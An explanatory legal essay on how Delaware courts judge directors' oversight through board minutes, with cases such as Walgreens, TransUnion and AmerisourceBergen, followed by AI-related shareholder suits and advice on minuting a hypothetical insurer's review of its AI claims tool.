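A software setting at Walgreens, the American pharmacy chain, prevented its system from dispensing fewer than five insulin pens, the number in the manufacturer's box, even when patients needed fewer. When government health programmes rejected claims for supplying too much at once, pharmacists resubmitted them with the same number of pens but changed the number of days the pens would last. The software used the changed figure, so it prompted patients to order refills too early. Walgreens later admitted that this practice had stopped the system's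 warning about premature refills from working properly. It paid $209.2 million to settle the government's case.

Walgreens shareholders sued the directors for responding too slowly to problems with insulin sales. Will (2024) dismissed the suit in *Clem v. Skinner*, relying largely on the audit committee's papers. The committee had learned in January 2017 that the Justice Department was investigating the sales. It met six times between April and October that year and received an update at each meeting. In October it learned the details of a whistleblower's allegations about the five-pen minimum, and by early April 2018 Walgreens had changed the software.

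The judge, Lori Will, wrote that claims that "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action necessarily fail". The shareholders had also cited older compliance failures at Walgreens as warnings, but none involved insulin pens. She held that general risks are not red flags of a specific disaster. By this reasoning, a report of faults in the insurer's fraud-scoring software would do little to prove that directors knew its claims tool was inventing exclusions.

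The second case concerned TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that had agreed in January 2017 to change its advertising and billing after a consumer regulator found them deceptive. Its lawyer, who had once worked for that regulator, advised that the company could wait for the regulator's approval before carrying out its full compliance plan. The regulator never gave its approval and later sued. In November 2022 a federal judge rejected the company's reading of the agreement.

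Will (2024) nevertheless dismissed the shareholders' claim in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*. The general counsel had passed the lawyer's advice to the board at least five times, and the directors could rely on it in good faith. Whether the advice "proved correct is beside the point", she wrote. The minutes and slides also showed that the company had removed the disputed billing feature from its website, paid the penalty, replaced the lawyer and set up a group to finish the work.

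TransUnion's records proved that its board knew the regulator thought the company was breaking its agreement. The shareholders used this to argue that the directors had chosen to break the law for profit. Will answered that "[i]mperfect compliance is not bad faith", and noted that the remaining disputes were about matters such as a heading in 19.63-point type that the regulator wanted in 24-point. A court would probably be much less sympathetic to directors whose minutes showed that they knew of a serious and continuing breach.

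Under her opinion, directors can be liable for ignoring legal violations but not for business risks that went badly. If the insurer's tool wrote poor sales forecasts and the board did nothing, the shareholders would probably have no oversight claim. Refusing valid insurance claims based on terms that don't exist is more dangerous, because it may break the law as well as lose customers.

### What the minutes left out at AmerisourceBergen

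In August 2020 Delaware judge Sam Glasscock allowed a suit against directors of the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen to continue. A subsidiary had collected the small surplus left in vials of cancer medicine and put it into syringes for sale, which led to contamination. Another subsidiary pleaded guilty to a federal offence, and the group paid a $260 million criminal penalty and $625 million to settle civil claims.

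*Caremark* (Dunshee, 2020), a post on a lawyers' blog, lists three warnings that the shareholders said the board had ignored. An outside law firm had reported that the part of the group containing the subsidiary was not integrated into the group's compliance reporting. A former executive had sued, alleging that the business was essentially illegal, and the company disclosed his suit in annual reports that the directors signed. Prosecutors had sent a subpoena, which was mentioned in the next annual report but not in the minutes of the board or its committees.

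Because directors had signed the annual reports, the court could treat them as knowing what was in them, and the missing minutes made it plausible that they had done nothing about it. The law firm Troutman Pepper, in a memo that Dunshee quotes, reads the ruling to mean that a red flag missing from the minutes is "equivalent to" one that the board never discussed. The firm's wording goes a little further than the decision had to, because the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and did not find that the discussion never took place.

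Later events suggest that the board may have done more than its minutes showed. It appointed a committee of one director, Dennis Nally, to investigate the claims. His seven-month investigation covered 77 interviews and millions of documents and produced a 365-page report. He concluded that the board had an adequate compliance system and had responded to the warnings. Glasscock found the conclusion reasonable and dismissed the case in November 2023, according to Midpage's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. John C. Chou* (2023). That was more than three years after the ruling on the minutes. A few sentences in the minutes about the subpoena might not have ended the suit earlier, since there were two other warnings, but they would have removed one of the shareholders' best points.

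Under Will's reasoning, the general paragraph about AI risk in many companies' annual reports is unlikely to count as a red flag. A disclosed lawsuit over the company's own AI system is more likely to count as one, and a board that approves such a disclosure should make sure its minutes record what it did next.

### What prosecutors ask

Companies under criminal investigation face a harder test than the one in Delaware. American prosecutors consider the quality of a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. Under Justice Department guidance, they mainly assess whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They are also supposed to distinguish a real programme from a "paper program".

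The September 2024 update of the guidance added questions about AI. Prosecutors may ask how the company assesses the risks of the AI it uses, whether it tests that a system works as intended, and how quickly it can detect and correct a system's bad decisions. They may also ask what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to judge the AI.

The insurer could answer the last question because it had handlers write 300 letters without the tool and found 3% of them wrong. A company couldn't answer it if it had recorded only that "a person reviews every output". TransUnion's minutes defeated a claim of bad faith because they showed directors trying, but a prosecutor reading the same minutes would also want to know whether the changes had worked. A planted-error score of 62 out of 100 would be much better evidence of a working programme than three years of green ratings, even though it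 looks mediocre in a board paper.

### Shareholder suits over AI

Several recent suits accuse directors of failing to control how their companies built AI products. None of the claims described here has been proved.

A shareholder sued current and former directors and officers of Adobe on 24 April 2026, after copyright holders brought class actions against the company in December and February. The *Adobe Derivative Complaint* (2026) describes the wave of earlier lawsuits against AI developers as "blazing red flags" that should have alerted the defendants. According to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026), the shareholder also alleges that Adobe's share price fell by more than 25% after the first copyright suit, and that its chief executive stepped down because of the "failed AI strategy".

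In *Rosen v. Pichai*, filed on 11 November 2026 in a federal court in California, the shareholder Phil Rosen accuses 13 directors and officers of Google's parent company, Alphabet, of "an unlawful business strategy". He claims that Google trained models on pirated datasets and extracted voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). Eslinger (2026) reports in Law360 that he also accuses the board of ignoring red flags while the company misleads the public. Rosen ties these risks to $169.6 billion of share buybacks, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*.

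Rosen has brought a similar case over Apple's voice products. The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that all the defendants knew of the violations, and describes the recordings in much the same words as his case against Alphabet. Alleging knowledge is much easier than supplying particular facts about what each board saw.

Will's opinions suggest weaknesses in these complaints. She doubted that trouble in one part of a company puts directors on notice of a different problem in another, so lawsuits against other companies are even weaker warnings. Suits against Adobe itself are better evidence, but the shareholder sued the directors only about ten weeks after the second of those suits. Walgreens' directors won even though their problem took more than a year to fix. The Alphabet case may be stronger if Rosen can show that the board knew specifically which data the company was using.

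These three suits are mostly about how companies obtained training data, and would not settle whether a board may rely on human reviewers. Cases about false AI claims are more relevant to that question. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when in fact people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders.

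The insurer could make the opposite mistake and exaggerate what its people do. Its statement that a person reviews every letter is true, but if its annual report said that human review "ensures accurate decisions", the committee paper showing that handlers missed 38 of 100 planted errors would be evidence that directors knew this was untrue. Someone should check the company's public statements about AI against the latest board paper before publishing them.

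### Transcripts, draft minutes and prompts

Minutes leave out most of what people said. AI note-taking software produces a nearly complete record, including half-formed ideas, jokes and a director's remark that she hadn't read the paper. If the insurer has proper minutes, SB 21 will usually prevent a shareholder who has not yet sued from obtaining the transcript. If nobody finished the minutes, the transcript is an obvious functional equivalent of them. If a suit survives the motion to dismiss, the shareholder can demand any kind of relevant document, including transcripts that still exist.

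Many companies delete notes and drafts once a committee has approved the minutes. A company can apply the same rule to transcripts, as long as it does so routinely and stops deleting as soon as it expects a lawsuit. Deleting a transcript after the newspaper story about flood claims would look like destroying evidence.

Software that drafts minutes, like software that drafts claims letters, can produce a fluent but inaccurate sentence that a reviewer misses. It may write that the committee "discussed the matter in detail" because minutes often contain that phrase, even if the discussion lasted forty seconds, and the secretary may approve the draft without noticing. If a transcript of the meeting survives, a shareholder's lawyer can compare it with the minutes.

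Chatbot prompts are a dated record of what a person was worried about. If a director of the insurer asks a chatbot whether a 1% override rate could mean that handlers aren't reading the drafts, gets a good answer, and says nothing at the meeting, her question would be better evidence than anything in the minutes that she had a suspicion and chose not to pursue it. In the Krafton case, the court's account included the chief executive's use of ChatGPT.

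Directors' conversations with chatbots may not be confidential, even when they concern legal advice. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protected documents a defendant had created with the chatbot Claude and later sent to his lawyers. He ruled this way because Claude is not a lawyer, the service's terms did not promise confidentiality, and the defendant had used it on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told the defendant to use it.

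In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material from ChatGPT, reasoning that using a software tool to prepare a case does not disclose the material to an opponent. The two rulings concern different people and partly different rules, and neither binds a Delaware court. A cautious director would keep legal advice out of a consumer chatbot, and a cautious board would have its lawyer approve any tool that listens to its meetings.

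### Whether good paperwork is enough

Critics of this system can argue that it rewards companies for producing documents. Walgreens' minutes were formulaic, with a typical entry recording that executives had "provided an overview of key legal and regulatory matters involving the Company". At TransUnion, the compliance officer told a committee that the company complied on three of the regulator's four points, and the court did not need to decide whether he was right. SB 21 strengthens this criticism because shareholders can now most easily see the records that management and the secretary wrote, while emails that might contradict those records have become much harder to get.

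Neither the Walgreens board nor the TransUnion board won on minutes alone. Walgreens had committee papers that named the insulin investigation, and the company changed the software. TransUnion's records described specific steps taken by specific people. Will wrote that the shareholders' claim against Walgreens "collapses considering that the problem was remediated", and bland minutes would not have shown her that. AmerisourceBergen had plenty of formal records, but its shareholders used what those records left out against it.

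Both arguments are partly right. Judges look for action, so a company that only files reports is at legal risk once it receives a specific warning. But at this stage they mostly accept the records' account of that action. Directors who ask for a fix and record in the minutes management's assurance that it worked will probably be safe in Delaware, even if it didn't work. They would be in a weaker position before a prosecutor or in an Australian court, where a regulator need not prove bad faith, as *ASIC v Bekier* showed.

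### Two minutes of one meeting

Suppose the insurer's audit committee has just discussed the quarterly AI page with its test results. The secretary could write this:

> The Committee received and noted the AI risk report. A detailed discussion followed. The Committee was satisfied that appropriate controls were in place, including human review of all output.

Or this:

> The Committee considered the AI risk report (paper 7). A director asked whether wrong letters were within the limit of 50 a month. The head of risk said probably not: two tests gave estimates of 61 and 67, both uncertain. A director asked why the tool should stay in use. The head of risk said that letters written without it were wrong more often (9 of 300, against 4 of 600 with it). The Committee agreed to keep the tool in use, except for the old flood policy. The head of claims will introduce a checklist for refusals by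 1 December. The head of risk will repeat the test with 300 planted errors and report in February. Internal audit will check the results against the raw data. One director preferred to suspend the tool for all refusals.

The first entry has some value because it proves that the paper reached the committee. But it doesn't identify any question, and the word "satisfied" is a liability because the attached paper shows that the insurer was probably over its limit. A shareholder's lawyer would compare the two and ask what had satisfied the directors.

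The second entry gives a judge the kinds of facts that helped Walgreens and TransUnion: what the directors knew, why they chose as they did, and who had to do what by when. It also records uncertainty and disagreement, which makes it more believable. It leaves out the directors' names, as minutes often do, and any legal advice, which belongs in a separate note that the company can withhold.

It is also the more dangerous entry if the committee forgets it. Once the minutes record that wrong letters probably exceed the limit, the directors can no longer claim nobody told them. If February passes with no checklist and no second test, this page will be the first exhibit in the shareholder's complaint. The secretary should therefore carry the three actions forward to every agenda until the committee closes them, and record its reasons for closing them in the minutes.
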